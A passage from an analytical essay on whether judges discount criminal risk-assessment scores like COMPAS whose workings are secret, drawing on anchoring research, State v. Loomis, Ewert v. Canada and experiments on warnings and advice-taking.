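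The table weakly supports a moderate discounting view, because irrelevant numbers had smaller effects than numbers from a party to the case. But these differences could be due to chance, and few studies varied only the number's relevance. Glöckner and Englich (2015) did. In one of their comparisons, the gap between high and low numbers was 0.74 when the number was irrelevant and 1.49 when it was relevant. In another, a high number had about the same effect whether it was irrelevant or came from a prosecutor. Each comparison had only 30 to 44 participants, so these results don't establish how far people discount a number because of its source.

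### From months in prison to a score of 8 out of 10

Bystranowski and colleagues included only studies in which people decided on an amount of money or a length of time. The dice also produced a number of months, which a participant could adopt as the sentence. A judge cannot do that with a risk score such as 8 out of 10. Whether anchoring carries over to risk scores depends on why anchoring happens, and psychologists disagree about that.

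On one account, people start from the number and adjust until they reach an answer that seems acceptable, which means they stop too soon. A decile score of 8 gives a judge no starting point for a sentence in months, so if this account is right, the score should have little effect on the sentence. The score could still affect the judge's private estimate of risk, especially if the judge misreads it as an 80% chance of reoffending.

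On another account, any number a person has just seen makes similar numbers come to mind. Oddly, this implies that a risk score of 8 should shorten the sentence if the judge was considering 20 months, because 8 is less than 20. Englich points out that this purely numerical account cannot explain why the effect changes when the number and the judgment concern different dimensions. The weak results for numbers that people merely come across are also evidence against it.

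A third account, called selective accessibility, gives the most reason for concern. When people consider whether a number might be right, they recall facts that fit it, and those facts stay in mind after they reject the number. A judge who sees "high risk" may think of the defendant's missed hearings and unstable housing. Dismissing the score would not make the judge forget them, and the effect would not depend on whether the score was expressed in months, in deciles or even as a number. But the evidence is mixed. If this account were right, asking people to compare the number with their own answer should strengthen anchoring, but Bystranowski and colleagues found no reliable difference.

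They also describe a theory in which the number changes how people use the answer scale but not what they believe. Someone who has just considered a sentence of nine months may regard six months as light without changing their view of the crime. If that is all anchoring does, a risk score would not make the defendant seem more dangerous, and anchoring would not affect a judge who only had to choose between release and detention, because that choice involves no scale.

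Readers tend to assume that someone had a reason for including a number in an official report. The dice experiment removed that assumption as completely as possible, but a courtroom leaves it in place. An untraceable risk score could therefore move judges more than a dice roll would, although part of that effect would reflect trust in the court that supplied the score.

Anchoring research applies more directly to the recommendation that comes with a score, such as the PSA's release conditions or Virginia's alternative to prison. A judge can adopt such a recommendation as it stands, just like a prosecutor's demand. An experiment that found that the whole report affected judges' decisions would not show whether the score or the recommendation caused the effect.

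A small shift in a judge's estimate of risk would also change few decisions. If a judge detains anyone whose risk they put above 45%, and a score they have rejected still raises their estimate by 4 percentage points, the outcome changes only for defendants they would otherwise have put between 41% and 45%. Anchoring could therefore be common among judges even though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report modest effects on actual decisions.

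### Hypothetical cases and real ones

The sentences judges gave after rolling the dice were hypothetical. A judge in a real case has a defendant in the room and may have to defend the decision on appeal. Bystranowski and colleagues mention some evidence that anchoring weakens when people know they will be held accountable for an accurate answer, or when they are warned about it, but they found too few legal studies to pool. In the older laboratory work that Englich reviews, neither a warning nor a wish to be accurate reduced the effect. Real files also contain more competing information than a short case description, but real judges often have less time than volunteers at a conference.

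Court records cannot show how much judges rely on a prosecutor's request, because prosecutors ask for more in more serious cases. This limits the evidence from the studies Englich cites, which include analyses of actual case files in which sentences followed the prosecution's requests and a study in which bail decisions depended on what the prosecution asked for. Laboratory studies can measure reliance because they assign the number at random. An anchoring test that used COMPAS scores is a closer guide to the effect of risk scores than any experiment in which the number was a sentence in months.

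If anchoring does carry over, judges would find it hard to ignore an untraceable score completely, but they could still give it much less weight than a traceable one. Suppose anchoring adds 3 points to both estimates in the running example. They rise from 50% to 53% after a traceable score and from 42% to 45% after an untraceable one, so the discount is still 8 points. A judge who meant to ignore the untraceable score would end up at 33% instead of 30%, so a small amount of reliance on the score would not prove that the judge trusted it.

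## What judges are told and know about a score's origin

A judge can discount a risk score for its unknown origin only after noticing that the origin is unknown. A bar chart in a presentence report looks the same whether or not anyone has tested the instrument behind it, so the judge has to ask or be told. In two Wisconsin cases from 2013, defense lawyers raised the issue after sentencing.

### The score in State v. Loomis

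Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three counts, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing. The presentence report came with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

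The same report included a caution that risk scores are not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the high scores as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He also assumed that Loomis had been involved in the shooting. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

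Horne listed the record and the score as separate reasons, but they overlap. The COMPAS report included 21 questions and answers showing that Loomis had 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. A judge who has already counted those facts should give the score less weight. Horne could not tell how much less, because COMPAS's maker, then called Northpointe, kept secret how it weighted the answers.

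Loomis asked for a new sentence. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused. He said he had used the score to corroborate his other findings, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

Horne was in effect claiming that he had not relied on the score at all. He knew his own reasoning better than anyone, but he was also defending his sentence against a challenge to the score. In the dice experiment, the number influenced sentences even though most participants called it irrelevant. In Horne's favor, the rest of the record was bad enough to explain the sentence, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

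Horne said the score changed nothing because it agreed with what he already thought. Even if he was right, he was not discounting it because he couldn't trace it. The Supreme Court accepted that he had not known about most of the problems it went on to list when he passed sentence.

### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed

Defendants have a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score calculated with a secret formula. The court answered that he could check the questionnaire answers and argue that the scores were wrong. It added that he and the judge had seen the same document. The court's answer addresses unknown inputs better than unknown weights, because Loomis could confirm that he had 12 earlier arrests without learning whether they added one point to his score or four.

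The court let judges keep using COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in the decision about supervision. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

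These limits are hard to apply together. A judge is allowed to use the score to help decide whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community, but not to help decide whether to choose prison, and a judge who finds that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She used the dictionary sense of "rely", which is to depend on something or place full confidence in it. Under that definition, a judge who weighs a score with everything else and adds two months because of it has only considered it, although a researcher would count the two months as reliance. Wisconsin judges can therefore honestly deny relying on a score that changed a defendant's sentence.

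The court also required five written warnings in any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment:

- The proprietary nature of COMPAS has prevented disclosure of how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
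- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Instruments also need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Judges who read the warnings attached to COMPAS scores in Wisconsin learn that the weights are secret and that no local test results exist. They need to know this to discount a score because they cannot trace it. But they also learn about possible racial bias and the limits of group data, which would be concerns even if the instrument were fully published. So if Wisconsin judges have given COMPAS less weight since 2016, we cannot tell from the warnings alone whether secrecy was the reason.

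The justices had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The two sides disagreed about how it used gender. The state believed that it compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis believed that it treated gender as a risk factor. Northpointe asked to file a brief on the instrument's history and accuracy, but the court refused over the dissent of Abrahamson, who wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

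Northpointe's brief would probably have left the weights secret, but it might have settled the question about gender. The justices had written arguments, a long hearing and Northpointe's offer of help. A busy trial judge has much less to work with and is unlikely to find out more than they did.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the warnings bind only Wisconsin's courts.

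### Why the weight is left to the judge

Judges in American trials screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. Under the Daubert standard, from a 1993 US Supreme Court case, the judge asks whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other experts have reviewed it. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail this test. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not decide whether he was right, because the state's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Rule 1101 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts both sentencing and bail decisions in federal courts, and many states have similar rules.

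The usual justification is that a sentencing judge needs a full picture of the person, including things a jury should never hear. The Constitution still sets some limits. In Gardner v. Florida (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence based partly on a confidential report the defense had not seen, because the defendant had had no chance to deny or explain the information. Wisconsin's courts apply the same reasoning to ordinary presentence reports. But access to a report does not ensure that anyone has tested the score in it.

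Appeals rarely fill the gap. In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is very difficult when the judge also named several proper factors, as Horne did.

Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment, and Washington State requires courts to consider risk assessment reports if they are available. Indiana's Supreme Court encouraged the use of such instruments in Malenchik v. State (2010), but added that the results are not aggravating or mitigating circumstances. These rules leave judges free to give the score almost any weight.

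### Whether the warnings produce useful skepticism

*State v. Loomis*, a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, argued that the Wisconsin warnings were unlikely to make judges meaningfully skeptical.

The warnings do not indicate how much to discount a score. A judge reads that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, but not which studies or how serious the questions are. The best-known study, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, found that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labeled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who knew about both the figures and the dispute would have at least some basis for deciding how much to discount a score.

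Skeptical judges also lack the means to adjust. The method is secret, there are few studies, and most judges are unlikely to understand the instrument. The comment cites Abrahamson's remarks as proof that even a supreme court struggled with it.

Finally, judges are under pressure to use the scores. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of recommendations for state criminal law, endorses their use in sentencing, and some states require it. The comment also cites research suggesting that people give extra weight to evidence that looks expert and empirical, seldom go against an algorithm's recommendation, and anchor on numbers.

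The first two reasons are convincing. In the running example, a traceable score of 70% moves a judge's estimate from 30% to 50%. After reading the warnings, one judge might still see a 90% chance that the score is informative and arrive at an estimate of 48%. Another might put that chance at 20% and arrive at 34%. Both have taken the warnings seriously, and the warnings don't show which judge is closer to the truth. The comment concedes that judges might discount too much and so fail to identify low-risk offenders.

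The court's warnings to judges include no accuracy figures, though the court could have provided some. Its opinion cites a 2010 California study in which the scale for general reoffending reached the conventional accuracy standard of 0.70 and the scale for violent reoffending did not. A judge who knew this could discount the violence bar more heavily than the general one.

The best defense of the court is that it did not rely on the warnings alone. It also restricted how judges may use the score and required them to give reasons that support the sentence without it. A judge who gives the score too much weight should therefore still be unable to impose a sentence that the rest of the record cannot justify. A warning can also be useful without producing exactly the right discount. If a judge fully trusted the score because they had never wondered about its origin, a warning that somewhat reduces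 that trust will usually bring them closer to the right weight.

This reply holds for extreme errors but not for moderate ones. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years, and the reasons that supported six years would have supported five just as well. If a score adds a year, the judge can satisfy the court's requirement by listing the other reasons. Those reasons are easy to find because they and much of the score come from the same criminal record.

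The third part of the criticism, about pressure and bias, is a prediction about behavior. The comment supports it with general psychology rather than any test of the warnings. Researchers have since run experiments on this kind of information.

### A judge who changed a sentence

A few months before Horne sentenced Loomis, Paul Zilly appeared in court in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a lawnmower and tools. The prosecution and defense had agreed on a plea deal of one year in the county jail, followed by supervision. According to ProPublica, Zilly first heard about his COMPAS scores at the sentencing hearing on February 15, 2013. The scores put him at high risk of violent crime and medium risk of reoffending in general.

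Judge James Babler said that the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", although one of the two scores was only medium. He rejected the plea deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, who co-created COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and had at first wanted to "stay away from the courts". He had gradually softened on this, but he still disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. After his testimony, in November 2013, Babler cut the prison term from two years to 18 months. He said that without COMPAS he would probably have given 18 months originally.

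Judges rarely put a number on the effect of a risk score, but Babler said the score had added six months to the prison term, lengthening it by a third. Those six months are only half of the gap between the one year in the plea deal and the two years he first imposed, so he would apparently have gone beyond the deal even without the score.

Brennan's testimony was only one of several things that could have led Babler to reduce the sentence. Since the first hearing, Babler had also had nine months to reconsider, a public defender had argued against the sentence, and Babler knew that the case was now drawing attention to his use of the score. The case alone is therefore not enough to establish that judges discount a score once they learn where it came from. To separate these influences, a researcher would need similar appeals in which the developer did not testify.

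In ProPublica's account, Brennan testified about what COMPAS was for and how much a court should rely on it. He did not reveal the weights, and the published excerpts contain nothing about whether the violence score was accurate. Babler may have reacted to learning that the instrument was built for another purpose, or simply to hearing its creator advise caution, and neither reaction would show that he minded the secrecy.

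Babler's figure is no more certain than Horne's claim that nothing would have changed. A judge reducing a sentence to 18 months has an obvious reason to say he would have given 18 months without the score. Babler had also already imposed 24 months, which could have kept the revised sentence higher than if he had started fresh. Cases in which a developer testified and the judge changed nothing are also less likely to make the news.

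Still, the first hearing fits the reliance view, because Babler cited the score as a strong reason for a harsher sentence even though nobody had explained to him what the instrument was for. The second hearing is at least consistent with the discounting view. If Babler's account is accurate, he was willing to set the score aside but had not thought to question it until someone else did.

Some judges learn about these instruments from colleagues such as Mark Boessenecker, a judge in Napa County, California, who trains other judges. He warned that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could score as low risk because he had a job, while a homeless drunk would look high risk. He told ProPublica that the risk factors were more useful for setting probation conditions than for deciding on prison. A judge has to know roughly what goes into a score to see this problem.

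### What Virginia's judges knew about a published instrument

Virginia publishes its Nonviolent Risk Assessment and the results of its testing, so a judge there can trace a score without calling the developer as a witness. For *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018) asked the state's judges how they viewed the tool. Between November 2017 and January 2018, they mailed an anonymous questionnaire to all 161 circuit court judges, who handle Virginia's felony cases. Eighty-five replied (53%), a high rate for a survey of judges.

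Only 29% of the judges called themselves very familiar with the instrument, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it and about half chose the answer in between. The instrument had been in use across the state for more than fifteen years, and every eligible case should have included a worksheet for it.

The judges who did not reply might have known less, since people tend to skip surveys about things they don't know. About 19 judges reported little or no familiarity. The true share of Virginia judges with so little familiarity would be 59% if every judge who did not reply was equally unfamiliar, and 12% if none was. It is probably well inside that range, but there is not enough information in the survey to narrow it further.

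Judges also rated themselves, and the question was about using the instrument in sentencing. A judge could know exactly how the worksheet leads to a recommendation without knowing who validated it or how often low-risk offenders are convicted again. So the 29% is better read as an upper limit on the share of these judges who had fully traced the score than as an estimate of that share.

Monahan and his colleagues also asked how judges used the results. About half said they always or almost always considered them, and about a third said they usually did. Around half said they relied equally on the instrument and on their own experience, while a third said they relied mainly on experience. These are self-reports, so they don't show what the same judges would have decided without the worksheet.

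A judge who says experience counts for more isn't necessarily discounting the score because of its origin. The survey did not compare the published instrument with a secret one. An earlier survey by Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt reached 137 judges in 37 states. Many of the judges knew about risk assessment but trusted their own judgment more. Chanenson and Hyatt described the sample as small and unrepresentative.

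Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019, *Risk and Resources*) found in follow-up interviews that some Virginia judges understood and welcomed the instrument, while others knew nothing about its function or empirical basis. For the second group, a published instrument is in practice no more traceable than COMPAS. These judges might discount both because they know nothing about either, or trust both because each arrived through official channels.

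Virginia's sentencing commission has referred to judges' "misconceptions" about the instrument and discussed how to inform them that a recommended alternative sentence counts as following the guidelines. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice quotes the passage in *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report*. A judge who wrongly believes that an alternative sentence departs from the guidelines might reject the recommendation for that reason, and an observer could easily mistake this for distrust of the score.

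One way to make judges learn about a risk assessment instrument is to require them to write about it. Abrahamson wanted Wisconsin's judges to discuss a risk assessment's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered one. Virginia's judges were asked about a lighter requirement, to give a written reason whenever they refused an alternative sentence to a low-risk offender. Six in ten thought it would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it. One judge estimated it would take 3 to 10 minutes per sentencing and called it "an unnecessary drag on our criminal dockets". Abrahamson's requirement would take longer, at least until judges had a standard paragraph to reuse.

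### When a court asks for the test results

In Wisconsin, judges were warned about the missing local validation study so they could weigh it, while Canada's Supreme Court treated a similar gap as a failure by the agency that used the scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess his risk. According to the Law Times digest of the case, he claimed that developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed they worked for Indigenous people.

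In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the majority agreed that the prison service had broken the law by continuing to use psychological risk assessment tools despite long-standing concerns about whether they were valid for Indigenous offenders. A statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to make sure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate. The vote was 7–2, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools* (2018). The court's plain-language *Case in Brief* (2018) says that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for the Indigenous inmates they make decisions about.

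The court in Ewert objected that nobody had established whether the scores were accurate, though it did not find that they were wrong. Under the rule for updating on a score that might be noise, an official in this position should discount the score and, where possible, find out how accurate it is. Ewert requires the agency to find out, which it can do by commissioning a study. Loomis leaves the discounting to a judge, who cannot commission one.

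Ewert is limited evidence of how judges make their own decisions. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the scores affected matters including security classification, parole hearings and escorted absences from prison. Prison and parole officials make those decisions. The judges were reviewing how the officials used the scores, and lawyers for both sides and several outside groups drew the judges' attention to the missing research. A judge at an ordinary sentencing hearing gets the score without that help. The ruling also came 18 years into Ewert's litigation, and the prison service could go on using the tools for most of that time.

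## Experiments that change what people know about a score

Judges Horne and Babler each sentenced one man, and nobody can rerun either hearing with different information about COMPAS. In an experiment, researchers can show randomly assigned groups the same defendants and scores, but tell each group something different about the scores. A difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must then come from the information. Researchers have tested the Wisconsin warnings this way, but with members of the public instead of judges.

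### The Wisconsin warnings, tried on people with jury experience

The most direct test comes from *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, in which Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) gave fifty past cases to 878 Americans with jury experience. The researchers knew which defendants had later reoffended. Participants saw a machine's prediction, with or without warnings about the machine's limitations. They estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, reported their confidence and decided whether to grant bail.

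The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

The estimates may have changed without changing the decisions because participants used a threshold, like the 45% line in the running example, and a discount only changes the outcome for defendants close to the threshold. Or participants may have taken the warning as a hint about what number to report, and decided about bail as they would have anyway. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by looking at defendants near each participant's threshold, where a real discount should change some decisions.

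Engel and Grgić-Hlača also tried to strengthen the warnings by putting them in plain language and telling participants how inaccurate machine predictions are, but the results stayed essentially the same. Adding more cases of violent crime made no difference either. The Harvard Law Review comment had complained that the warnings don't tell a judge how much to discount. Participants who learned about the low accuracy had at least part of what the comment wanted, and the warnings still did not change their bail decisions.

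In the main version, participants first decided without the machine's prediction and then had a chance to revise. People may stick with a decision they have already made, even after a warning. Order also mattered in an experiment on spotting liars, where people relied much more on an algorithm's flags when they saw them before watching the videos than afterwards. So Engel and Grgić-Hlača ran a version with no first decision, which is closer to a courtroom, where the score is usually in a report the judge reads before deciding. The warnings did not change bail decisions in that version either.

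Participants became clearly less likely to follow the machine's advice only when the researchers combined feedback after each case, money for correct answers, and strong graphic warnings. But they then rejected the advice more often when it was more accurate. A judge who reacted like this would discount accurate scores more often than inaccurate ones. Warnings have done more good in medicine, where people who read about an AI system's risk of error became less likely to follow its incorrect recommendations. A participant in a medical task may be able to see that a recommendation is wrong, whereas a judge cannot tell from a defendant's file whether a prediction will come true.

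The experiment's main limitation for the dispute between the two views is its comparison group. Participants who got no warnings couldn't trace the score any better than those who did, since neither group received its weights or test results. The experiment therefore measures the effect of learning that a score has problems. Measuring the discount for untraceable scores would have required a group with a fully documented score. The warnings also cover more than secrecy, so the change in risk estimates may have had nothing to do with secrecy.

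### Why the researchers did not test judges

Engel and Grgić-Hlača had used a similar design before. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) explain in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* that they preferred laypeople because they worried that differences among judges would distort the results. Judges differ in how much computer advice they already get, which cases they know and what their communities think about jail.

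Differences among judges are not a very good reason to experiment on laypeople instead. If chance decides which judges see which version, those differences even out across the groups, just as they do with laypeople. The harder problem is finding enough judges. Researchers can recruit large groups of laypeople, but they then have to assume that judges would react the same way, and judges' training in evidence might well make them react differently to a score they cannot trace.

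In the 2019 experiment, participants predicted whether each of fifty defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, read that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and predicted again. The advice had a small effect, mostly toward predicting that the defendant would not reoffend. Participants became more responsive to the advice only when they were paid to follow it. Paying them for correct answers made no difference, nor did telling them after each case whether the defendant had reoffended.

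The researchers built their own formula for the experiment instead of using COMPAS, the best-known untraceable score, because they were unsure what a COMPAS score predicts. The company does not reveal how it calculates its scores.

Participants read that the replacement formula was 68% accurate, but they did not know its inputs or weights. It predicted that 18 of the fifty defendants would reoffend, and 24 did. Three-quarters of its errors were defendants it wrongly predicted would not reoffend. Those numbers imply 12 errors, so the formula was right in 76% of these cases, and a participant who weighed its advice by the stated accuracy would have discounted it slightly too much. Because every participant read the accuracy figure, the experiment cannot show how much weight people would have given the same formula without one.

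### COMPAS scores with a disclaimer, and COMPAS scores moved by three points

Another experiment, which did use COMPAS, recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them into three groups of 75. All the workers judged the same forty Broward County defendants from a short description of each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and record. Each worker earned $1, plus $2 for predicting more than 65% of the cases correctly.

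The first group saw only the descriptions. The second also saw each defendant's COMPAS score and read that COMPAS was machine-learning software. The third saw the score with a disclaimer modeled on the Wisconsin warnings. The first group was right 54.2% of the time, the second 51.0% and the third 53.5%, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS alone would have been right 65.0% of the time.

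This doesn't show that participants ignored the scores or the disclaimer. Accuracy would stay the same if the scores led participants to change ten right answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to right ones. Some participants said they ignored the scores, some said they relied on them heavily, and others said they used them as a starting point or as a check on their own view. None mentioned the disclaimer when explaining how they had used the scores.

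The disclaimer also covered only one of Wisconsin's five warnings, the one about studies that question how COMPAS rates minority offenders. It didn't mention secret weights or missing local tests, so it gave even participants who took it seriously no reason to think the score was hard to trace.

In a follow-up, the researchers lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by 3 points for one group of participants and raised it by 3 for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Both groups then gave their own risk scores for the same forty defendants. The average was 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised scores.

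The two scores shown for a defendant never differed by more than 6 points, so the participants' averages moved at least a third as far as the scores did. The researchers put the figure at 57%, averaged over the defendants. They interpret this as anchoring, but it may not be the kind found in the dice experiment, where the junior lawyers knew their number was random. These participants had good reason to believe that a COMPAS score was informative. Someone who was unsure about a defendant and followed the updating rule, giving a plausible score half the weight, would produce much the same result.

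Whatever the cause, the participants relied on scores whose weights and testing they knew nothing about. This counts against the strong form of the discounting view, at least for laypeople. They also accepted scores the researchers had deliberately made wrong, which suggests that people may correct few of a faulty instrument's errors. But none of them saw a traceable version, so they may have been discounting the scores already. Full documentation might have raised the 57% figure or left it unchanged.

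Experiments on laypeople provide limited evidence about judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that participants in this kind of study lack expertise and make predictions, not decisions. The stakes are also lower, since a Mechanical Turk worker who trusts a bad score loses at most a $2 bonus, while a judge may send someone to jail.

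### Whether people give better scores more weight

Discounting is useful only if people give good scores more weight than poor ones. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether they do.

Green and Chen built a risk assessment from US Justice Department records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released before trial. It predicted who would be rearrested or miss court, as 29.8% of these defendants had, based on age, type of offense, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear. Mechanical Turk workers then made their own predictions with its help, and others did a similar task with loan applications. Green and Chen varied how they presented the assessment and how participants worked with it.

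Nearly every version made participants more accurate, but none led them to match their reliance to how well the assessment performed. Participants were also poor at judging the assessment's accuracy and their own, and their responses to the assessment showed racial bias.

People can become more accurate without learning when to trust a score. If someone moves every guess halfway toward the score, and the scores are usually better than the guesses, the guesses improve on average, even though the person follows bad scores as readily as good ones.

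Green and Chen did not vary the assessment's origin, so someone could fail their test and still discount a secret score. Their result does weaken the argument that a judge who knows nothing about an instrument might learn from experience to discount its scores by the right amount. The participants couldn't judge the assessment's accuracy after using it repeatedly, and a judge gets less feedback than most experiments can provide.

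The evidence on documentation is also discouraging. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which people relied even on algorithms that researchers had described as inaccurate. People also trusted algorithms that were reputed to be accurate but produced random numbers. In another study they cite, people performed no better with simple models than with black boxes.

The comparison between simple models and black boxes comes close to testing the effect of traceability, because anyone can see how a simple model reaches its answer. But how well people predict is a poor measure of how much they discount a score. They might give a visible model much more weight than a hidden one and still predict no better, for instance because they also follow its mistakes. The result does suggest that showing judges the formula won't by itself improve their predictions.

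### What legal professionals say and what they do

In late 2022, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law or law enforcement for *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (2025). About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% were paralegals and 29% came from law enforcement, with some overlap. About 29 people (2.8%) were judges, too few for the researchers to analyze separately.

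Each respondent read descriptions of eight Broward County defendants with COMPAS scores between 3 and 8, a range that left out the obvious cases. Respondents estimated the chance that each defendant would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The study attributed the second estimate to one of three sources: a survey of 286 people like the respondent, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm. The number was the same for all three.

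The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

This is the *w* from the updating rule, except that it ignores direction. If a respondent's first estimate is 30% and the advice is 70%, moving down to 10% scores 0.5, the same as moving up to 50%, though probably few people move away from the advice.

Whatever the source, 79% of respondents gave the advice less than half the weight, relying more on their own judgment. The table compares the sources and includes results from a similar experiment that Kennedy ran earlier on a national sample.

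| Comparison | Professionals | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the judge, compared with the survey | 12% more | 7% more |
| Weight given to the algorithm, compared with the judge | 6% more | 6% more |
| Final distance from the survey's advice, compared with the judge's | 6 points farther | 3.5 points farther |
| Final distance from the algorithm's advice, compared with the judge's | 1 point closer (could be chance) | 2 points closer |

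The algorithm's lead over the judge is small, and among professionals it is clear on only one of the two measures. An extra weight of 0.06 would move the estimate in the running example by 2.4 percentage points. Still, there is no sign that these professionals avoided the algorithm.

Respondents read that "computer scientists and criminal justice researchers" had developed the algorithm from thousands of past defendant records. This description included respectable developers and a rough method, but no inputs, weights or accuracy figures. The experimenters deliberately avoided any hint of past accuracy. No respondent read about a private company that sells its scores and keeps the formula secret, and they might have reacted differently to one.

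Respondents didn't know the experienced judge's name, reasoning or track record, so they couldn't easily trace the judge's advice either. Comparing the algorithm with this judge therefore shows whether people mind advice from a machine, but not whether they mind advice they can't check.

After the predictions, Kennedy and colleagues asked respondents why they did or did not trust the advice. Many complained that they lacked information needed to trace a score, such as what data the algorithm used or how its makers had built it. One distrusted the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating", but had given it 4.5% more weight than other sources received. Another called algorithms unreliable for predicting human behavior but had adopted the algorithm's estimates completely. By contrast, a respondent who wrote that "Algorithms are good" had given this one no weight at all.

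Not all of these respondents were contradicting themselves, since someone who discounts a score only partly can truthfully complain about the missing information and still use the score. It is harder to explain the respondent who adopted every estimate this way. But we don't know what the doubters would have done if they had known what the algorithm was calculating. They might have moved further toward its estimates, which would mean they had been discounting them.

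Kennedy and colleagues cite earlier research on other computer systems that found surprisingly little correlation between how much people say they trust a system and how much they use it. This makes surveys of judges, such as the one in Virginia, hard to interpret.

The word "algorithm" is another problem, because in interviews before the survey, most legal professionals did not recognize the tools they often used as algorithms or AI. A judge could therefore tell a researcher that algorithms have no place in court and see no conflict in using a bench report that includes a PSA score. Respondents' comments at the end of the survey about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing were more negative than positive, but they may have been thinking of something more futuristic than a points table.

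But in another experiment, cited by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people followed advice much less when they thought it came from a statistical method than when they thought it came from a human. The participants, the task and the description of the source may all affect the result, so Kennedy's 6% should not be treated as a general fact about how people see algorithms.

### When the source of a recommendation mattered

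The same respondents took part in two more experiments. In one, they imagined being a judge deciding whether to issue a search warrant. Either an anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program had identified a robbery suspect with 75% confidence. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher with the program or the eyewitness than with the informant. Kennedy and colleagues write in their introduction that support was also higher with the program than with the eyewitness, but their results show practically no difference between the two.

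In the third experiment, respondents sentenced a defendant with no record who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but respondents also saw a low-risk rating and a recommendation of 2 years. Depending on the version, the recommendation came from a prosecutor, a probation officer, an experienced judge or an algorithm that "judges and computer scientists" had developed. Respondents then chose a sentence of between 1 and 20 years.

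The source of the recommendation did affect sentences here. Respondents stayed closest to the recommended two years when the recommendation came from the prosecutor or the probation officer. They chose significantly longer sentences when it came from the judge or the algorithm, with little difference between those two.

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that respondents saw prosecutors and probation officers as adversaries of the defendant, and so gave extra weight to their lenient recommendations. For the same reason, a judge who suspects an instrument of rating everyone high would trust a "low" score from it. If this explanation is right, legal professionals can adjust the weight they give a recommendation according to who made it and what that person probably wanted.

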